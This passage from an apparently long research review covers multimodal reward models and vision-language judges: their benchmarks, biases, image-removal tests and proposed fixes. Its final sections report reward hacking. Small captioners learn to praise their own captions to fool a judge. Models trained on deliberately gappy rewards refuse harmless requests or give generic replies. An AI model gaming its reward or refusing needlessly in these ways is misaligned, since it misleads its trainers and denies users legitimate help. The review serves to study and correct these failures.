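If the model with images gives the labelled winner a probability of 80% and the text-only model gives it 95%, the pair's weight is only 0.19, because the wording alone nearly identifies the winner. If the text-only model gives it 20% instead, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the wording doesn't explain but the image may. The developer discards the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

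The repair raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. Repaired reward models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers to a question. On MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4o graded with the images for this test, the VLM's answers averaged 3.26 without selection, 3.43 when the standard POVID-trained reward model chose them, and 3.71 when the repaired one did. On LLaVA-Bench, the standard POVID model scored 69.6, below the 73.3 achieved without selection, while the repaired one scored 73.8. The repair worked without new labels, which suggests that the datasets contain useful visual information that ordinary training leaves unused. But accuracy was still almost 12 points lower on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

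### What the two main benchmarks contain

Benchmarks with pairs from many sources should make it harder for a reward model to score well by relying on patterns specific to one dataset. The two most common, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, both report pairwise accuracy.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, collected 1,250 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination. They took the hallucination pairs from the POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V datasets, and the general pairs from two other collections. To make the test difficult, they ran four small VLMs as judges on these pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. People then removed unclear or mislabelled pairs. The remaining 318 pairs, on reasoning, did not go through the VLM filter.

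The filter removes pairs that an obvious shortcut would solve, but it may leave pairs that the opposite shortcut would solve. If small VLMs favour vivid answers, the pairs they all misjudge will mostly be those in which the vivid answer is worse, so an evaluator that favours plain answers would score well. Consistent with this, Phi-3.5-Vision, which was not among the four filter models, chose correctly in only 22.4% of the hallucination pairs. An evaluator that always chose the other answer would score about 78%, well above GPT-4o's 67.6%. Phi-3.5-Vision's low score could come from the wording of the answers or from mistakes that small VLMs share when processing images. Length alone doesn't explain it, since the chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average.

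The filter also complicates one of the paper's main conclusions, that VLM judges are weakest at perception. Li, Wei and colleagues found error rates above 67% on questions about whether something is present or what it is, compared with 41.8% on reasoning, but they had selected the perception pairs because VLMs failed on them. On randomly sampled pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, assembled 5,211 pairs, and these differ greatly in how much they depend on the image:

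- **Knowledge and mathematics.** The same model wrote both answers, so differences in style give little away. Experts checked the reasoning in the correct one.
- **General preference.** Either both answers are correct or both are incorrect, so checking them against the image may not settle which is better.
- **Social bias.** A typical question asks whether the person in a photo is rich or poor, and "unclear" is always the right answer. A rule that always picks "unclear" would score 100% without any images.
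- **LaTeX code.** The chosen answer is the original code and the rejected one comes from a model, so authorship may be a clue.
- **Short questions about pictures.** One answer is right and the other is a wrong option or number. Wording offers few clues here, though common sense may still help.

For long answers, Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to count major omissions as errors, so an overly generic caption such as "this is a photo of a person" counts as incorrect. The rule improved agreement among annotators and avoids CHAIR's bias towards captions that say little, but accuracy on these pairs reflects omissions as well as hallucination.

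An image-removal test is needed to tell whether a model's scores depend on the image or on shortcuts, because accuracy on either benchmark can't distinguish the two. Li, Wen and colleagues ran this test on their datasets, and Zou and colleagues ran it on prompted judges.

### Better scores from text-only training

Some of the best results of 2025 and 2026 come from training reward models on more text, even though this seems likely to make things worse if they already rely too much on it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained separate reward models on more than ten datasets, some about images and some purely textual. All the models were based on a VLM. The table gives accuracy in percent for a selection.

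| Training data | Type | VL-RewardBench: hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench: short picture questions | Multimodal RewardBench: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | images | 92.4 | 79.5 | 65.3 |
| MMPR | images | 95.5 | 84.0 | 69.8 |
| R1-Reward | images | 78.4 | 84.1 | 67.9 |
| Tulu-3 | text only | 60.4 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| Olmo-2 | text only | 57.6 | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| Ultra-Hard | text only | 62.6 | 85.8 | 68.5 |

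The models trained only on text did at least as well on Multimodal RewardBench as those trained on image data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the safety and mathematics content of the text datasets. The text-trained models did far worse than the image-trained models on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. The final BaseReward model was trained on seven datasets of both kinds, totaling 2.8 million pairs, and scored 92.2% on the hallucination pairs.

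These gains don't contradict the findings of Li, Wen and colleagues. In a text-only pair about a mathematics problem, the text contains everything needed to judge the responses, so the model can learn to recognize sound reasoning. Removing the picture from a question about it takes away the evidence but keeps the label, so the model has to guess from style. The text-trained models' scores on short picture questions suggest that they also kept the underlying VLM's ability to answer questions about images.

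The very high hallucination scores call for more caution. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they used overlap with the RLAIF-V training data, which the benchmark drew on. On the overlapping pairs, the reward models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, against 60 to 64% for models not trained on that data. On the other 921 pairs, this lead disappeared. BaseReward's training data included RLAIF-V, so the overlap probably raised its score of 92.2%.

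Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, went further and taught a reward model to reason about preferences before it received any images. Their model is generative, meaning that it writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns from 400,000 text-only preference pairs by reinforcement learning, earning a point for the right verdict and another for the right format. The parts that process images stay frozen.
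2. It practises on 20,000 pairs about images and videos in which GPT-5's captions replace the pictures. It then learns to reproduce its own best caption-based reasoning from the pictures.
3. It trains on 20,000 pairs with the actual pictures.

The next table shows VL-RewardBench accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version. The baseline is a generative model trained on the same multimodal data.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
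|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 |
| MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 |
| MSRL without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| MSRL without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement is on general questions. The gain on hallucination is 3.7 points, or about 28 of 749 pairs, and it disappears without the final image stage. The 4-billion-parameter version shows the reverse, with accuracy up 5.8 points on general questions and 15.1 on hallucination. Text training can evidently help on hallucination pairs too, so the larger model's results aren't enough to conclude that models learn general judgment from text and grounding from images. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the smaller model used the images better or got better at spotting suspicious wording.

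The caption stage also carries a risk. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a VLM trained with both images and captions earned as much reward as one trained with images alone, but improved less when it later had to work from the image (by 0.12 instead of 0.32 on the task's scale). MSRL may avoid this because it returns to images after the caption stage and has the model write its own caption before judging.

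Preference training can also weaken a VLM's use of images without lowering its preference accuracy. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling (2026)* studies the related task of scoring generated pictures against a prompt. A small VLM trained on human preferences reached 66.3% accuracy on preference pairs, but its average score on tests of visual understanding fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Its score on one of these tests, WhatsUp, fell by 18 points. Adding a method called CrossPairs restored nearly all of the lost ability but left preference accuracy at 66.3%, so that figure alone would not have shown any difference between the two reward models.

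### Equal benchmark scores, different choices

Li, Fan and colleagues found similar differences among reward models for text answers. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen VLM, using captions from the web and altered copies of them. In a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence, for example, the fence might become blue. Changing one word keeps the author, length and style the same, so it is hard to tell from the text alone which caption is the original. Other alterations, such as shuffling sentences or adding the end of another caption, are easier to detect from the text. The largest version used no human preference labels and scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, above GPT-4o's 65.8%.

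When they instead trained the layer to prefer human captions to the VLM's own, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It also picked more hallucinated captions when given several to choose from. Like Cui and colleagues' critic, the layer could fit its training labels by recognising whether a person or a model wrote each caption.

They also sorted altered captions into two groups by how clearly CLIP detected the change, and trained a separate scoring layer on each group. The first layer scored 59.7% and the second 60.3% on the Multimodal RewardBench categories used for comparison. On VL-RewardBench, the first scored lower on hallucination pairs (72.0% to 78.4%) but higher on reasoning pairs (63.4% to 56.8%). An overall score can therefore hide a substantial difference in how well two reward models detect hallucination.

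A higher benchmark score also did not reliably mean better selection. Li, Wei and colleagues reported correlations above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement from letting a judge choose among eight answers, but that result covers only six judges and one set of exam-style questions. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation for their reward models across captioning and question-answering tasks. The scoring layers trained on altered captions did not reduce hallucination when they chose among 16 captions by the same VLM. A layer trained on the VLM's own correct and incorrect outputs reduced CHAIRs by 5.1 percentage points, although it scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the others. CHAIR was used both to label the captions in that layer's training data and to measure the result, so the improvement may come partly from choosing captions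 that mention fewer objects.

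## 2024 to 2026: vision-language models as judges

Because a VLM judge needs no preference training, a developer can use the strongest general model available and change the criteria by rewriting a sentence. FLEUR took this approach to captions in 2024. The same year, a benchmark called MLLM-as-a-Judge compared the judgments of general VLMs with those of people on a much wider range of tasks.

### How judges are prompted and checked

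The MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark has 4,414 images with instructions, taken from 14 datasets and covering captioning, mathematics, reading text in images and interpreting infographics. Six VLMs, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, wrote the answers. The judge rates one answer from 1 to 5, picks the better of two, or ranks several. Comparing two answers is the most common task, with 7,756 pairs.

A common prompt has the judge consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Of these, only accuracy requires the image. In the version that Zou and colleagues print, the judge must also ignore the order and length of the answers, write one or two sentences of analysis and then name the winner. Researchers then measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the same answer as humans.

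Ratings of single answers can be too uniform to be useful, at least from small models. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had six open-weight VLMs with up to 8 billion parameters score how well 173,810 AI-generated portraits matched their written descriptions. Nobody had removed the bad portraits, yet Qwen2-VL's scores averaged 82.8 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.8. They also counted high scores whose explanations mentioned few of the details in the description. These made up 6.0% of LLaVA-1.6's verdicts and 22.3% of the smallest model's. But this measure compares the explanation only with the description, so a judge could do well by rephrasing the description and ignoring the portrait.

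### Removing the image

Zou and colleagues gave six judges the same pairs with and without the image. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, in percent.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without | VL-RewardBench: with image | VL-RewardBench: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
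| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

Seeing the image added less than 3 points to any judge's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and two judges did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, where more of the pairs concern hallucination, the image added between 1.9 and 4.0 points. Trained reward models had learned text-only shortcuts from their preference data, but these judges were not trained this way on the benchmark's pairs, so their accuracy without images must come from something else.

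### Preference for the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues' explanation is informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone, then defined

informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one

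For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the difference was 59.0 points. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, and extra detail was misleading there. If GPT-4o's accuracy on the other 68% is a, then

0.68 × a + 0.32 × (a − 59.0) = 66.45

This gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 85.3% on pairs where the more informative answer was better and 26.3% where it was worse, which matches the published figures. If both kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o would be right 55.8% of the time. When Zou and colleagues balanced the benchmark by removing pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

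A rule that always picked the more informative answer would agree with people on 68% of the original pairs. This is slightly better than GPT-4o and about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest of the paper's eight judges at 67.6%. Accuracy in the high sixties on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a judge checked anything against an image. The bias toward more informative answers is also the opposite of BLEU's, which gave lower scores to the more detailed systems in the 2015 COCO challenge.

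More informative answers are usually longer, so the informativeness bias could just be language models' known preference for long answers. In a test of this, GPT-4o padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition until the lengths nearly matched. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so length explains only part of it. But the padding may have kept the bias high, since repetition makes an answer worse and the padded answer was usually the less informative one.

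According to Zou and colleagues, judges choose the wrong answer even when they can answer the question correctly themselves. They give examples but don't count how often this happens. In one example, GPT-4o gives the correct heading when asked directly what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. As a judge, it rejects the answer with that heading, wrongly placing the heading on the right-hand page, and picks a longer answer that contains the same error. In another, Phi-4-multimodal describes a laptop as black, but as a judge it faults a caption for not mentioning that the laptop is silver, a mistake from the other caption.

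In both examples, the judge repeats the false claim as if the image confirmed it. The candidate answer seems to have changed the judge's description of the image. This is a more serious problem than if the judge had detected the error but not penalized it, because telling a judge to give accuracy more weight would not help if it treats the false claim as true.

### Other explanations for the small drop

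The small effect of removing images may partly reflect the benchmark, since a judge could often pick the preferred answer without the image. But GPT-4o was wrong on a third of the pairs even with the image, so there was plenty of room for the image to help.

The overall figure also obscures a difference between the two kinds of pair. Images raised accuracy more where detail was misleading, and removing them increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. If the image reduced GPT-4o's bias by 10 points, its overall gain of 0.99 points would combine a 7.8-point gain on pairs with misleading detail and a 2.2-point loss on the others. A judge can therefore make noticeable use of the image on the pairs that need it, even if its average accuracy suggests that it ignores the image.

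Accuracy drops much more on other test items. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) replaced images with a grey square or with images from other items, and the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3-VL model fell close to chance. Half of their items concerned image editing, where the judge compares two images as answers. A judge can't evaluate these from the text, so the comparison with Zou and colleagues' results mainly shows how much an image-removal test depends on its items.

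The informativeness labels are another possible weakness, since GPT-4o was both the labeller and one of the judges. People agreed with its labels on 91 of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench. Random labelling errors would mix the two groups and make the measured bias smaller. Errors that reflect GPT-4o's preferences could inflate its measured bias, but LLaVA-1.6-34B's was even larger, at 60.2 points.

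The study's treatment of human preferences is harder to defend. It compares people with their own labels, so by definition they have no informativeness bias. Yet people did show this bias in one of the labelling errors that Zou and colleagues found, where they preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a picture to one that correctly said there were too many to count.

Errors of this kind can make even a perfect judge look biased. Suppose that the more informative answer is truly better in 72.5% of pairs and that one human label in ten is wrong at random. The labels would then favour the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, as they do in the benchmark. But 23% of those labels would be wrong, against 4% of the rest, because the less informative answer is truly better less often, so errors make up a larger share of the labels favouring it. A perfect judge would score 77% on the pairs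 where the label favours the less informative answer and 96% on the others, an apparent bias of 19 points.

Zou and colleagues corrected the errors they found before running their tests, which should reduce this problem, although the same people made the corrections and tested for the bias. Label noise at this rate could account for about a third of GPT-4o's 59 points, but not for an accuracy of 26%, which is far below guessing.

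### Comparing answers with a corrected version

If a judge can answer a question correctly, one possible repair is to have it answer first and then compare the candidates with its own answer. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on pairs with misleading detail from 26.3% to 31.8% but lowered it on the others from 85.3% to 80.7%, and overall accuracy fell. The judge began rejecting correct details that were missing from its own answer. In one case, it rejected the better description of some street signs because its own answer left out their location. CIDEr and SPICE had the same fault, penalising a caption for an object that was missing from every reference caption.

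Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidates instead:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image and removes claims that the image doesn't support. "Boeing 747" might become "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one.
3. It compares the original answers with the merged version and picks the better one.

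Every detail in either candidate now has a counterpart in the reference, unless the judge removed it for a stated reason. The table shows percent accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge before and after the change. The last column averages the two groups, which gives the accuracy each judge would have if half of the pairs contained misleading detail.

| Judge | More informative answer better | Less informative answer better | Both equally common |
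|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 56 → 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 60 → 68 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 56 → 69 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 57 → 65 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 54 → 58 |

The gains are large for a method that needs no training and only doubles the time per verdict. Giving the judge a caption of the image did not help GPT-4o, so the benefit comes from checking the claims in the answers. But even with BIRCH, no judge does much better than guessing when the more informative answer is worse.

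The remaining errors arise at two points. The judge may fail to correct a false claim, as when GPT-4o left "5.2 million" likes in the merged answer for a chart that showed 5,200 million. The judge may also choose the more detailed candidate even when the merged answer is right. BIRCH also depends on how accurately the judge can read images. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained only 3.3 points overall, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o.

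### Changing the picture instead of the text

FOIL changes a word in the caption and keeps the image, while GridWM-Judge, the benchmark in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes the images. It uses a simulator in which an agent moves through a grid of rooms, for example picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. After a successful run, a program makes a small change, such as moving the goal, and repeats the same actions, so that the agent now fails. The judge sees pictures from one run at a time and decides whether the agent succeeded. In the main test, it also sees a successful example that shows what the task is.

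Both runs in a pair have identical text, so a judge that ignored the pictures would have to give both the same verdict or guess. The table shows results for 432 pairs, in percent. Tossing a coin for each run would get both right in 25% of pairs.

| Judge | Accepts the successful run | Rejects the failed run | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
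| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 93.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 93.3% of failed runs, but it also rejected nearly all the successful ones. If every response contained a valid verdict, the figures imply that it gave both runs the same verdict in 87% of pairs, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects almost everything and Qwen3-32B accepts everything, yet their ordinary accuracy, averaged over both kinds of run, would be nearly the same, at 52% and 50%.

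The benchmark also tests whether verdicts stay the same when only the presentation changes. Across ten judges, reversing the order of the pictures changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of cases, compared with 12% for added image noise and 9% for changes in visual style. Reversal made 136 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 92 others. None of the 180 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but each used only about 18 cases, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects.

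A judge that gives stable verdicts is not necessarily accurate. In a small test without the successful example, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict whether the pictures came as one combined image or as separate images, but it accepted only one of 18 successful runs. GPT-4o accepted five with the combined image and 14 with separate images, although differences in prompt wording may have contributed. GPT-5.4 accepted 52% of a larger set of 442 runs, so the small test gives little idea of its usual behaviour.

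These failures do not all come from neglecting the pictures. For 98 pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with a written record of selected facts about each run that left out the goal and the outcome. GPT-5.4 then got 76.5% of the pairs entirely right, up from 46.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.9%, up from 60.2%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reading the pictures or working out the goal from them. A judge that has this difficulty may rely heavily on the image and still be wrong, and an image-removal test would not identify the cause.

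The prompt also affects accuracy. On the same pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both runs right 22.4% of the time when asked directly, 54.1% with a structured verdict, and 36.7% when it also had to write a structured rationale. Asking for more reasoning did not reliably help, and a model's accuracy with one prompt is a poor guide to its accuracy with another.

Good results in the grid did not carry over to more realistic scenes. On 100 pairs from simulated 3D interiors, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97% of successful runs but also 79% of failed ones, and got both right in only 20% of pairs. GridWM-Judge shows that recent models can give a verdict on images without reliably responding to the change that should reverse it. It includes no hallucinated text, so it doesn't measure how often these models would accept an invented object in a description.

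### Finding the fault in an answer

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers meant for blind and partially sighted people, who often can't check them. The answers describe short videos of streets, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one of 12 kinds of fault into each correct answer, such as leaving out an obstacle or falsely calling a path safe. The judge could name up to two kinds, and two random guesses would include the right one 17% of the time.

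GPT-5.4 identified the fault in 52.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.9%, and the best of five open-weight judges, Qwen3-VL-8B, in 24.6%. Unclear faults explain few of the misses, since two annotators who checked 200 answers found the intended fault in 94.8%. The two strongest judges did worst on answers that omitted evidence, failed to ask for clarification, or contradicted themselves. A reader can spot a self-contradiction without the video, so vision is not the only problem.

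Picking the better of two answers is easier than identifying what is wrong with the other. GPT-5.4 chose the correct answer over the faulty one in 65.4% of pairs, counting only those where it chose the same answer in both orders. When the two answers had the same meaning but one contained redundant text, GPT-5.4 consistently chose the longer one in 2.9% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4.1%, and MiniCPM-V4.5-8B in 80.3%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thus show little of the length bias of smaller judges, at least when the extra text is redundant. The test does not show whether they also resist extra detail that is false.

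As a judge, GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the dataset's correct answer in 94.2% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 73.3%. Zhao and colleagues treat this as self-preference, which assumes that the dataset's answer is always better. A strong model may sometimes write a better answer than the dataset's, so part of the 94.2% could be good judgment. Human verdicts on the same pairs would separate self-preference from good judgment.

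Zhao and colleagues' fix gives the judge the output of other vision programs, including an object detector and a depth estimator, and has it work step by step, checking for one group of faults at a time. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.4 to 6.0 points, depending on the dataset. In an experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B, the step-by-step procedure mattered more than the vision programs. Removing the procedure lowered accuracy from 29.8% to 21.1%, while removing the programs lowered it to 25.9%. The full method takes 64 to 124 seconds per answer instead of about 13.5.

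Kumar and colleagues build a similar procedure into the written response of their judge, MJ1. It first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, applies the criteria and scores each answer from 1 to 10. MJ1 describes the images first because VLMs attend less to them as their own text gets longer. FaithScore had used similar steps but ran them with separate models.

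Before any training, this prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing pairs and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 multimodal reasoning pairs. The second gain amounts to eight or nine pairs and could easily be chance. Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on about 70,000 pairs, rewarding it for picking the right answer and for reversing its scores when the two answers swapped places. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, which mostly concerns generated images, MJ1 averaged 77.0%, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.2% for GPT-5 and 59.7% for GPT-4o. On multimodal reasoning, the category closest to judging answers about an image, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% and MJ1 scored 76.4%.

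Newer general models are clearly better judges than GPT-4o on this benchmark, but their higher accuracy does not show whether they rely on the image. MJ1's written checks do not show whether it does either. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle produce consistent descriptions and verdicts that do not depend on the image, though they consider this difficult because the model has to commit to its description before it evaluates the answers.

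### When an extra candidate changes the winner

A judge that ranks several candidates at once can also change its winner when a worse candidate is added. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-32B three images generated from the same prompt, and it picked image A. When they added a fourth image, made for a different prompt, it picked image B instead. The same judge had rated the fourth image 1.1 out of 10, and that image lost to both A and B in direct comparisons.

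To measure how common this is, they added 50 different worse images to each set, one at a time, and checked whether the winner depended on which one they added. As a control, they added 50 nearly identical copies of a single worse image. The table gives the percentage of sets in which the winner varied.

| Judge | Different worse images | Near-identical copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 |
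| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 |

These figures come from a search over 50 images. A single added image changed the winner about as often as a single copy or a grey square did, so the effect is smaller in any one comparison, but it still matters when a developer uses the judge thousands of times on sets that keep changing. The main experiments used generated pictures, but Chang and colleagues found the same effect with Qwen3-VL-8B on text answers from VL-RewardBench.

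Averaging the verdicts over different orders, the usual remedy for position bias, left most of the effect in place. Chang and colleagues instead show the judge only two candidates at a time, in both orders, and add up its log-odds:

margin(A over B) = log-odds of A when A comes first + log-odds of A when B comes first

If the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. They add up to a margin of 0.98, so A wins. A single comparison with B first would have picked B. Adding the log-odds from both orders cancels out any fixed advantage for whichever candidate comes first.

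The method then drops any candidate that loses to a rival that also beats everything the candidate beats, and ranks the rest by number of wins. This made the choices more stable, and the excess over the control fell to at most 1.4 percentage points for all five judges. The method requires 56 comparisons for a set of eight candidates instead of one message. In a test with human ratings of nine images per prompt, its choice achieved 38% of the possible improvement over a random pick, compared with 28% when the judge saw all nine at once.

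## 2025 to 2026: training models against multimodal rewards

Developers who trust a VLM judge to compare answers can also use its scores as a training reward. When captioning researchers trained systems against CIDEr, the scores rose, but many of the systems invented more objects. VLM judges have an informativeness bias, so training against them might be expected to produce longer, more detailed answers, but the results of some recent experiments were cruder.

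### Captions that praise themselves

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) trained small captioning models on scores from a VLM judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which compared each caption with a reference caption and rated it from 0 to 10. The 2- and 3-billion-parameter models learned to praise their own output instead of describing the picture. On most test images they wrote sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The 3-billion-parameter model received a high training reward, but GPT-4.1 preferred its captions to those of the untrained model in only 7.8% of comparisons.

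Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the overall score with a checklist for each image. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the image, captions from five VLMs and the captioner's own caption. It then writes yes/no criteria for whatever the captioner missed or got wrong. Criteria for serious errors, such as hallucinations, have a weight of 3, and lesser ones have a weight of 2 or 1.

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

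The 7-billion-parameter captioner trained this way beat its untrained version in 70.8% of GPT-4.1's comparisons. But the model that checks the criteria during training reads only text, so the image affects the reward only through the checklist, much as it once affected captioning metrics only through reference captions. A caption that mentions an invented dog still gets full marks if it meets every criterion and none of them covers the dog. This gap may not have mattered much in practice. GPT-5.4 gave the trained captioner the lowest hallucination penalty of all the models compared, including some up to ten times its size, and human experts ranked its captions above all the baselines'.

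*CapRL* (2025) also avoids overall scores, because judges and reward models may favour long or short captions regardless of quality. Instead, a language model that sees only the caption answers questions about the image, such as the colour of a frisbee, and the captioner earns reward for correct answers. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. The reward favours coverage, and an invented detail lowers it only if it leads to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found that CapRL's captioner often added that its description contained enough information to answer any question. They compare this to the self-praise, but the remark would not help answer a question, so it is less clearly a way of raising the reward.

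Other problems are harder to spot without the image. *CCCaption* lists severe hallucinations and excessive length among the side effects of reinforcement learning for captioning. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that using overall scores as rewards often reduces hallucination by making captions omit more, as using CHAIR did. Its method has a judge use the image to check each difference between the caption and a reference, and records false claims and omissions separately.

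*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) penalises only the words that a checking model links to a hallucination. The rate of flagged errors fell and then levelled off, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model was not learning to deceive the checker. This is weak evidence, because the rate could also level off once the model had learned which errors the checker misses, and a rate that kept falling could reflect real improvement. An independent check of the answers would be needed to distinguish deception from improvement.

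### Rewards with known gaps

Yao and colleagues built rewards with known weaknesses to see how VLMs would exploit them. In their main task, the model receives an image and a request and must decide whether to answer or refuse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on example responses, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. The rewards are short programs rather than learned reward models, so readers can work out what each one encourages.

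The simplest, called outcome-only, depends on whether the model refuses and on a label for the request:

| Request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

If a request has probability p of being risky and is otherwise harmless, refusing scores 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering scores the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better when p is above one third. The basic training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless requests, so refusing everything without looking would average +0.12 points per request, and answering everything would average −0.12. A small penalty for each word also favours short refusals. Yao and colleagues chose this imbalance deliberately.

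The answer-aware reward reduces the imbalance and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer:

keyword points = 3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that the response contains)

This is close to the recall part of ROUGE and also does not use the image. The third reward, discussed below, adds visual evidence.

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, judged whether each of the trained model's responses was reward hacking. It also received the image, the request, the request's risk label and a reference answer. Its instructions defined reward hacking mainly as refusing needlessly or giving a generic reply. The hacking rate is the share of all responses that it judged to be reward hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among responses that the training reward scores higher than the model's response before reinforcement learning. The table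 gives hacking rates in percent for the test set without ambiguous requests.

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | With visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models and models trained on the answer-aware reward hacked less, but neither change stopped the hacking. After outcome-only training, the judge scored 54.9% of the largest model's responses lower than before. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose slightly, but 26.4% of responses still scored lower. Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model trained on the outcome-only reward.

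For the smallest and largest models, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The comparison shows that the responses the reward favours contain more failures than average, but it can't establish that training caused them because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response to the same request was also a failure. The before-and-after scores are better evidence of harm. With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's average fell by 0.98 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

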